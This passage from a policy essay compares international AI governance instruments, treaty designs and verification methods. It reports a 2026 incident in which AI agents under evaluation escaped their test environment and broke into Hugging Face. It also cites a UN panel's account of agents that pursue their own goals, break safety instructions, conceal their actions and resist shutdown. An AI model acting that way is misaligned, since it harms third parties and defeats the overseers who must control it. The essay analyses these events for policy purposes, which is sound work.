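| US National Security Memorandum | Yes: weapons, cyber attack, autonomous behaviour | A developer's consent | Let the government test the model | None | October 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, both, in the preamble | Training with more than 10^25 operations, or designation | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the market | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
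| China's Interim Measures | No | Offering a chatbot or similar service to the mainland public | Pass a security assessment and file the algorithm | Suspension of the service | August 2023 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Yes: weapons, and loss of control in future | None | None | None | September 2024 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Loosely: AI should stay under human control | None | None | None | October 2023 |
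| Bletchley Declaration | Yes, both | None | None | None | November 2023 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes, both | None | Work towards shared risk thresholds | None | Target of February 2025, missed |
| Companies' Seoul commitments | Loosely: "severe" risks | A threshold that each company sets | Publish a framework; stop if no safeguard works | Bad publicity | February 2025 |
| G7 code | Yes: weapons, and models that copy themselves | None | Test, monitor and share information, voluntarily | None | October 2023 |
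| Council of Europe convention | No | Ratification by a state | Assess and reduce risks to rights | No fines | Not yet in force |
| UN resolutions and Global Digital Compact | No | None | None for developers | None | 2024 |
| US-China statement in Lima | Yes, for nuclear weapons only | None | Keep human control over their use | None | November 2024 |

Eight of the 13 texts clearly name a catastrophic risk, and two more refer to one loosely. Only three back a measurable trigger with a legal penalty: Biden's order, the EU Act and China's Interim Measures. The Interim Measures never mention catastrophe, and Biden's order was revoked in January 2025. Since then, only the EU Act has combined such a trigger with a reference to catastrophic risk.

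All three enforceable texts are domestic or EU law. A government can give orders to companies on its territory or in its market, but an international text requires governments that want different things to agree, and they give up almost nothing by issuing a warning. Drafters also had no agreed way to test for danger, so the laws relied on training compute or a public launch.

Biden's order took effect quickly but lasted less than 15 months. The EU Act has survived, but the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), two years after the Act entered into force. If training compute kept doubling every five months, as the 2025 AI Index estimated, it grew about 28-fold in those two years. The first models to face the Act's fines are therefore very different from those its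 drafters knew.

### Three outside standards

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) credited governments with useful first steps but concluded that their plans "fall critically short". *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. Its 25 authors include four scholars at Chinese universities, as well as the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

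Their main proposal is for rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could then support the same law. The table compares this and their other requests with the closest provision in a 2024 instrument.

| What the paper asks for | Nearest match |
|---|---|
| Strict rules that start when AI reaches a capability milestone | The thresholds companies set for themselves under the Seoul pledge |
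| Registration of frontier models and monitoring of supercomputers | The American reporting duty, since revoked |
| Compulsory incident reports | The EU duty to report serious incidents |
| Outside auditors with deep access from the start of development | None; the American institute tested models by agreement |
| A safety case, in which the developer must show with evidence that risks are acceptable | None in law |
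| Power to license or halt development | None; the EU and China can stop a company from supplying a product |
| At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | None |

The 2024 instruments were strongest on giving governments information and weakest on letting them intervene during development, but even that information was limited. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to do more than collect the results of "voluntary or underspecified" tests shortly before release. That criticism fits the American order, under which a company that had run no tests had no results to report.

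Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in capability triggers. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, so a law that waited for an alarming result might apply too late. They therefore want large safety margins and put the burden of proof on the developer.

Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on a stricter standard in Beijing in March 2024. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research group FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Wasil and Durgin list Bengio, Russell and the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang among the main signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five limits.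 No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyber attacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

To enforce these limits, the scientists wanted governments to register the largest models and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Scientists met again that September, in Venice, and added a call for emergency preparedness, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes.

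None of the instruments in the first table imposes a general legal ban on models that cross these lines. Biden's order and the EU Act treat several of the same abilities as risks to report or manage, so a company may build a model that has them. The companies' promise in Seoul to stop at a threshold is closer to a red line, though each company sets its own threshold.

The Beijing list would be hard to turn into law as it stands. Even a library helps weapon designers a little, so someone would have to decide when help becomes "substantial". Later work has widened the list without settling such questions. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers seven areas, including children's safety, autonomous weapons and human rights, but cautions that participants did not fully agree on its specific red lines.

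Some proposed treaties would also cover far more models than either law. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggested thresholds for oversight ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The lowest is about 1/300 of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A treaty with that threshold would cover many harmless models unless it had a quick way to exempt them.

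The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants an international AI regime with ways to verify compliance. Its *Global Governance of AI* divides such a regime into seven building blocks: bans on the most dangerous practices, safety standards, joint technical work, emergency response plans, a way to share AI's benefits, checks on whether countries comply, and institutions to run it all. It found no existing initiative that covered emergency response or compliance checks.

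Emergency response would include, for example, a plan for several governments to act together if an AI-assisted attack shut down their power grids. The finding on compliance is fair for agreements between states, but too sweeping if it includes EU law, which provides for inspections and fines. There has been some progress on emergencies since 2024, as the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though it serves only those two countries.

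These three standards are less independent than they look. Bengio, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped write the *Science* paper and signed the Beijing statement, and the Future of Life Institute repeats the Beijing list in its account of red lines. All three groups also start from the view that catastrophe is a serious possibility. A reader who doubts that won't be troubled that the 2024 instruments fall short of the standards.

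### What experts feared in May 2024

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had evidence that many experts were more worried about other harms. In May 2024 it asked 348 experts in 68 countries, about half of them from the UN's Western group, about harms over the next 18 months. The table gives the share who were "concerned" or "very concerned" about each one.

| Possible harm | Share |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
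| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control | 42% |

Because of the 18-month limit, these answers do not establish that the governments at Bletchley had worried about the wrong danger. The period ended in November 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so an expert who had foreseen the break-in could still truthfully have answered "not concerned".

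A short horizon also makes dangers that build up slowly look smaller. If an expert saw a 10% chance of a serious loss of control within ten years, with the risk spread evenly, the chance within 18 months would be only about 1.6%. Many people would find the first figure alarming and the second tolerable, although both describe the same belief. Disinformation was already widespread in 2024, so the time limit hardly affected how people rated it.

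The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) had separate questions on how likely human extinction from AI was over "the next decade or two" and how great its impact would be.

Among respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six said AI agents could have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. Of all respondents, 74% expected technical progress to speed up.

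Three-quarters of the experts polled worried about military use of AI, which can cause mass casualties, yet the EU Act, the Council of Europe convention and both UN resolutions exclude it. On this evidence, military AI was the most serious omission from the 2024 texts. The poll gives no reason to think that the drafters spent too much effort on frontier models.

Expert opinion at the UN had also changed by July 2026. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that the UN's scientific panel had found no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The panel's members were not the people polled in 2024, so comparing the two groups can't show how any individual's view changed.

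### The case for resilience

A more considered objection is that focusing on catastrophe leads governments to misdirect their effort. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the view behind this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, and argued against treating it as something like a separate species.

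Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed the argument that November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will be slowed more by how slowly people and organisations change than by the technology. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so governments can't rely on making every model safe or keeping it away from criminals. They argue that governments should spend more on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

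The first table supports their claim of neglect. The legal duties it lists fall almost entirely on those who build or supply AI, and none fall on the hospitals, water companies or laboratories that would have to cope with an attack. Biden's order contained one such protection in another section, which told agencies to make federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. That check could stop someone from obtaining a dangerous sequence, whichever model had helped design it.

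Resilience is also the better answer to open models. Compute thresholds and fines cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but software companies can still fix the flaws that a model might exploit.

Bengio and colleagues had already replied to part of this argument in 2024. They too wanted tools to detect and resist AI-enabled attacks, but they warned that more capable systems would eventually get around defences designed by people. Stronger defences, they argued, would depend on AI that developers would first have to learn to make safe. They also called the choice between present and future harms a false one, because the two often have similar causes and remedies.

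Slow adoption delays some dangers more than others. A hospital may take years to let AI plan treatment, and its caution protects patients in the meantime. But an attacker can use AI to hack a victim that hasn't adopted it. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, and see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks with easily checked results. These findings offer some reassurance about AI improving itself without people, but little about hacking, because an attacker can easily check whether an attempt has worked.

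A government could keep the EU's duties on developers and still accept most of Kapoor and colleagues' case for resilience. They favour a wide range of defences, including aligning models, and criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI down. None of the 2024 instruments was meant to slow AI down, except the American chip controls, which were meant to hold back China.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

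In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps, and the activity came mainly from a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

Most of the 2024 instruments would not have restricted a model before its release. China's Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. The Council of Europe convention generally exempts research on systems not yet available for use. The Bletchley Declaration and the UN resolutions impose no duties on developers at any stage.

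Biden's order would have been the most useful. Its reporting duty began with training, so if training took more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have had to tell the Commerce Department about the model and any relevant test results. But section 4.2 did not separately require companies to report accidents, and it gave officials no power to stop the evaluation. Trump had also revoked the order 18 months earlier. The companies' Seoul commitments also cover models in development, and OpenAI had signed them, but no regulator could use them to demand an explanation.

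Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the EU Act. Zhang Ying (2026), in a commentary for *Internet Law Review*, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That supports the narrower reading, though the Act's preamble supports the broader one. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

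OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. California officials, however, said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a compulsory report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, and noted that the EU's AI Act leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be to require one.

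The AI Office has since tested its powers by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents that summer. It did so because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it was ready to take "all necessary steps" to enforce the Act. The requests do not settle whether the Act's duties extend to unreleased models, though a formal decision or a court case could.

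GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses. OpenAI's own report shows why near misses matter. Before the Hugging Face breach, staff saw signs of trouble in late May and again in June but let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). A duty to report the first signs would have given a regulator several weeks to ask questions. Hugging Face might also have been warned if the law required the regulator to pass such reports on.

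### The UN panel's brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, to the break-in. The brief's main conclusion is that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents, especially as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio lists three conditions that researchers had long expected to be dangerous in combination: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three were present in a real system that summer.

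The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, a familiar problem with known remedies. The lesson it considers more serious is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Better security around a test would limit the damage from such an agent but would not correct the training that produced it.

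The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt. The panel made no recommendations, as its mandate requires, and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It noted that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. That is a good argument for sharing incident reports internationally. The Advisory Body had proposed such sharing in 2024, but governments left it out of the UN Dialogue's agenda.

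In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) think the panel chose the wrong emphasis. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and the company's design and oversight were at fault. They object to language that gives software human motives because it draws attention away from the people who made the decisions. They argue that ordinary legal liability is reason enough for governments to act, without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

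They are right to insist on the company's responsibility, particularly since its staff had seen the early signs. But the panel's account of how training produces such behaviour doesn't excuse anyone, because a developer that knows its methods can cause it has more reason to take precautions. Liability has limits in a catastrophe, since compensation can't undo mass deaths and, as the panel mentions, the losses can be too large for one firm to cover. For smaller incidents, though, liability has an advantage over most of the 2024 instruments, because a company that damages somebody else's systems may have to pay whether or not it has released the model.

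## Whether wide membership and strong safety rules conflict

The strictest lasting rules on frontier models came from the EU, which has 27 member states. The UN's 2024 resolutions, on which every country could vote, did not address catastrophic harm. Governments may not have to choose between many members and strong rules, and in September 2026 they tried both approaches within a week. On 22 September, the Dutch government published a call from 21 countries and the European Commission for compulsory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By 26 September, the United States and China had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

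### The argument for small groups

The case for starting with a few countries has four steps:

1. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models.
2. An agreement between the governments that can give those companies orders would therefore cover most of the danger.
3. Fewer governments can agree faster, because each extra one brings its own demands. Where decisions need consensus, each one can also block the text.
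4. A small group can therefore get stronger rules sooner, and other countries can join later.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies heavily on this reasoning. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, and each would check the other's compliance independently. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that runs the agreement. Other states with power over AI development could join the council later, but the draft aims to limit the number of parties so that the council can respond quickly.

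The UN's weak consensus texts lend the third step some support, as Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) points out.

But the argument depends mainly on an unstated assumption in its second step, that the governments able to restrain the leading developers want to do so. Reducing the parties from 193 to two removes 191 possible objections, but the two remaining governments are the ones whose objections matter most. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar, pointed out in an essay for Just Security that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in using that power.

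### The argument for wide membership

The opposite case starts from the fact that AI crosses borders:

1. A model built in one country can cause harm in any other.
2. Developers who dislike an agreement's rules can move to a country that has not joined, or new developers can start up there.
3. The rules must therefore apply wherever somebody could build or run a dangerous model.
4. Governments are less likely to enforce rules that others wrote for them.
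5. The countries that would have to comply should therefore help write the rules.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made much of this case in 2024.

The Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, opened in 2001, is a precedent for the fourth step. It had 76 parties by late 2024, according to ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024), but China, Russia, India, Indonesia and Egypt stayed out. Because countries had unequal status in the original drafting, governments eventually started new negotiations at the UN, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in December 2024. The precedent also supports the other side, because the smaller group had a working treaty two decades earlier.

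The second step matters most. If nobody outside a few countries could build a dangerous model, the rest of the world would have little to comply with. Moving abroad is still difficult for a frontier developer, which needs tens of thousands of advanced chips that the US government can withhold. But the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years.

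The two arguments partly concern different periods. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and cheap or open alternatives. A few governments can control the most dangerous abilities only while that gap is large. If it shrinks, an agreement between them won't protect anyone from a developer elsewhere, so a small agreement would need to add members before then.

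### The record from 2024 to 2026

Four cases show how loosely the number of members and the strength of the rules went together:

- The EU AI Act has 27 states behind it and can impose large fines on frontier developers.
- The New Delhi Declaration has 89 countries behind it and no warning comparable to Bletchley's.
- The American and Chinese presidents needed only each other's consent in Lima, yet their statement on nuclear weapons has no means of checking compliance.
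- In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries named biological weapons and evasion of human oversight as severe risks, a day after leaders of ten countries had agreed a text that named no such danger.

The first two cases fit the idea that wide membership and strong safety rules conflict, but the other two don't. The Seoul texts make the best comparison because they came from the same summit and hosts, and the larger group's text was more specific about danger. However, neither text was binding, and China didn't sign either.

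The EU's strength comes more from its institutions than its size. Its governments can outvote a minority, its courts can enforce the result, and companies want to sell in its market. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons needs consensus. The UN's scientific panel is another partial exception to the conflict between wide membership and strong safety rules. All UN members could take part in creating it, but governments do not approve its reports. As a result, it has written more frankly about loss of control than the General Assembly did in 2024.

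Voting rules and the wishes of the leading states therefore explain these results better than the number of members does.

### Five ways around the conflict

Several designs try to combine wide membership with firm rules.

| Design | How it would work | Members | Voting | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI agency | Sets standards, investigates incidents and verifies compliance | Probably open to all UN members | Not specified | AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material |
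| Framework convention | A general treaty first, detailed protocols later | Open to all; each state chooses its protocols | Set by the treaty; often consensus | Leading states can skip the protocols |
| Conditional treaty | Audits above a compute threshold, and a pause if the risk is too high | Must include the United States and China | Safety institutes judge the risk; no voting rule for states | Tests cannot prove that a model is safe |
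| Constituent assembly | States write a binding treaty and create a shared AI laboratory | Open to all; the first seven states help set the rules | Weighted by population and GDP | The leading powers could be outvoted |
| Stronger existing bodies | The UN, OECD, summits and safety institutes coordinate their work | Different for each body | Each body's own rules | Most results would be voluntary |

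### An international AI agency

In 2021, Chesterman proposed an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The IAEA is based on a bargain in which countries share the benefits of nuclear energy and promise not to use it for weapons.

The Advisory Body said that such an agency for AI could set safety standards, monitor systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states keep their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. But it did not recommend creating one. Its consultations had found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and it thought that nobody had yet justified giving one enforcement powers. It limited its recommendations to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

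It also doubted the comparison with nuclear energy. Nuclear weapons need particular materials, mostly under state control, and are expensive to build and hard to hide. Companies as well as states hold the most powerful AI, and turning AI into a weapon may be neither expensive nor hard to conceal. Chesterman raises the same difficulty and adds that international organisations seldom give companies a seat, although companies make many of the important decisions.

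The Advisory Body found other models useful. The International Civil Aviation Organization's safety standards work because countries can deny market access to airlines that ignore them. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to set rules against money laundering, has no treaty. It relies on members reviewing one another and on the damage a bad review does to a country's reputation. The task force shows that a small group's rules can spread widely, though many countries that now follow them had no say at the start.

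The Advisory Body suggested three developments that might justify formal talks on an agency: the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 arguably met the first condition. The Advisory Body also warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear, which is a good argument against its own decision to wait.

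### A framework convention

Under a framework convention, states first sign a broad treaty that establishes general aims, principles and institutions. They then negotiate protocols with specific duties.

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a hybrid that covers many subjects but sets firm obligations from the start wherever states already agree. To keep the other subjects from staying vague, they would list the planned protocols with a timetable and set up the means of verification at the beginning.

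*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues) outlines nine possible protocols on sharing benefits, reducing risks and making legitimate decisions about advanced AI. Under this proposal, only a joint international laboratory could develop systems above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop those above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) similarly proposes using the UN Dialogue to pursue a single framework with annexes that governments could negotiate separately.

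Environmental treaties show that agreeing on a broad convention first and adding stricter rules later can work well or badly. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol, which limited rich countries' emissions, took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Governments added a strong protocol to the 1985 ozone convention within two years. Its members restricted trade with countries outside it and later paid for poorer members to change their technology, and every UN member eventually joined.

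The ozone treaties are the best evidence that wide membership and strong rules can go together. But ozone was a much easier subject than AI, because a few companies made the harmful chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and no great power thought its military future depended on those chemicals.

### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty whose duties begin at a compute threshold. It would apply to companies and governments, including their military models, and would work like this:

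1. AI safety institutes set the threshold and revise it as methods improve.
2. Above it, the institutes or other public bodies test each model during development, with access to its internal workings.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management.
4. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, the member states must make sure that development pauses.

The treaty is "conditional" because a pause depends on the result of an audit. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, which most of the 2024 instruments did not cover.

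The treaty's main weakness is the audit, because tests can't reliably rule out a dangerous ability. Britain's AI Safety Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. An official would therefore have to make a partly subjective judgement that could cost a rival country's company billions of dollars. The treaty would also not work without China, which is not a member of the existing network of institutes.

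Some related plans would ban all training above a higher threshold. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty sets this threshold at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the ban would have covered a model that anyone could download in July 2024.

### A constituent assembly

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, an advocacy project, wants states to write an AI treaty the way American states wrote the US constitution in 1787. Guerreschi argues in *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* that summits which depend on unanimity and vetoes will never produce strong rules. An assembly would instead decide by vote, initially weighted by each state's population and GDP.

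The project does not give a formula for weighting votes. If population and GDP counted equally, China would have about 17% of the votes, the United States about 15% and India about 11%. A small country such as Costa Rica would have less than 0.1%, compared with about 0.5% in the General Assembly. Weighting would therefore shift votes from small developing countries to large ones. The United States and China would together have about a third of the votes, so the other members could outvote them even if the two agreed.

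Guerreschi accepts that the treaty needs both powers for safety but expects other states to join first. To attract them, the assembly would fund a shared laboratory with at least $15 billion and give temporary economic and political advantages to the first seven states and AI companies to join. That funding would not be enough to match the leading developers. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026 alone, about 35 times that minimum.

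### Strengthening existing bodies

Other researchers think new treaties would take too long. Scholefield and colleagues summarise two versions of this view. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect different groups of states to join different bodies, whose voluntary agreements and shared norms could prepare the way for later treaties. Huw Roberts and others propose that an expert body identify common goals and help existing organisations exchange information.

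Better coordination between existing bodies is the easiest plan to start, and much of it is already happening. The safety institutes test models together, the OECD collects companies' reports, and the UN panel reviews the science. But coordination cannot create powers that none of these bodies has, such as the right to inspect a developer.

### What access and computing power are supposed to buy

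Most of these plans offer benefits, such as access to models, shared computers or money, to countries that do not build frontier AI. In return, those countries would accept rules on development, refuse to host developers who break them, and help to trace chips. The offers are therefore incentives to comply as well as a matter of fairness.

A treaty that guaranteed access to advanced AI models would give governments security that a contract with an American company does not, because the US government can cut off that access at short notice. Winter-Levy describes how Anthropic gave governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model, in 2026. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, its more limited public version. Washington later lifted the restriction.

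Sharing also carries a risk of misuse, and Ho and colleagues warn that this could limit what an international body could safely distribute. The Advisory Body's more modest plan avoids most of the problem by paying for small and medium-sized models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language. But a government might not accept burdensome restrictions in return for so little.

Trade could be a stronger incentive than benefit-sharing. Robert Trager and others propose that an international body certify countries that enforce its standards, and that certified countries restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This might bring in smaller states, but only if the United States and China took part. Their consent matters most, and benefit-sharing does little to win it because both already have their own models.

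### Why verification limits every design

A government that agrees to restrain its developers needs to know that its rival is not secretly training a larger model. Scholefield and colleagues compare four kinds of check, which run from the most feasible to the least:

- customs and financial records that show who is buying chips
- satellite images and electricity data that reveal large data centres
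- inspections of data centres and developers
- devices inside chips that record their location or detect unauthorised clusters.

The easier verification methods can locate computers but reveal little about what the computers are doing. Inspectors need access to a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and that access could expose the developer's valuable secrets. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training processes. Devices in chips might eventually reduce the need for such access, but they require more research, and governments might have to replace or modify chips already in use.

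Limiting an agreement to two countries doesn't avoid the difficulty of monitoring. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring to be hardest across major geopolitical divides, such as the one between the United States and China. More members could help, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make essential chips or chipmaking equipment and could compare export records. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, suggests that such countries could also supply independent evaluators and neutral inspectors.

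### Proposals from middle powers

Middle powers, which have considerable wealth or technology but do not lead in AI, became much more active in 2026. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how the leaders of Norway, Canada, France and Finland built a coalition partly by text message. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president published a two-page paper that suggested a global supervisory regime. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

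The 21 countries behind the September call came from Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the United States and China were missing, which left doubt about whether global rules could follow.

The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security followed on 10 November. It states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere joined as well as governments. This partly answers Chesterman's point that companies lack a seat, though a declaration creates no legal duties for them.

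France also took the subject to the UN Security Council, which on 23 September held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI. The Council's 15 members can adopt decisions that bind all 193 UN members, so in principle it could impose safety rules without a new treaty. But the United States and China can each veto a decision. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser repeated Washington's objection to global governance at the meeting.

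Middle powers have some leverage. Winter-Levy recommends that they find positions in the AI supply chain that the United States would be reluctant to lose, and thinks this would help them in almost any future. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match either leader alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. So far they have mostly discussed using this leverage to secure access for themselves. Using it to demand safety rules would be riskier, because Washington could respond by cutting off that access.

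### Sceptics of agreement between rivals

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks preventive agreements are nearly impossible because the United States can regulate its own companies and needs little from other countries, both leading powers guard their models as strategic assets, and governments change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can finish a treaty. Leicht also argues that many governments had not understood what was at stake, since they bargained so little when the United States sorted them into tiers for chip exports.

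Leicht instead expects narrow deals after a crisis, like the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Chatham House takes a similar view. It notes that the Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety rules and the 2008 financial crisis led to stricter banking rules, although experts had known about the risks beforehand.

Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested this theory. Within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, the Security Council had met, 21 countries had called for compulsory testing, and the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel. The channel is the sort of narrow, reactive deal that Leicht predicted. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit that produced it brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps could stop problems from escalating. A columnist in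 The Straits Times wrote in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that "nothing of significance was agreed" at the presidents' next meeting.

But the theory is hard to disprove, because its supporters can explain any failure to agree by saying the crisis was not bad enough. Leicht's view that middle powers know and care less about AI than the leading countries also looks dated. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

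Leicht and Chatham House both advise governments to prepare for a crisis, and Leicht suggests short, separate proposals that leaders could adopt at an emergency meeting. This is sensible advice even for those who hope for a treaty sooner. But leaders at such a meeting will not wait for 193 delegations, so countries that want a say in the agreement need to influence the drafts before the crisis begins.
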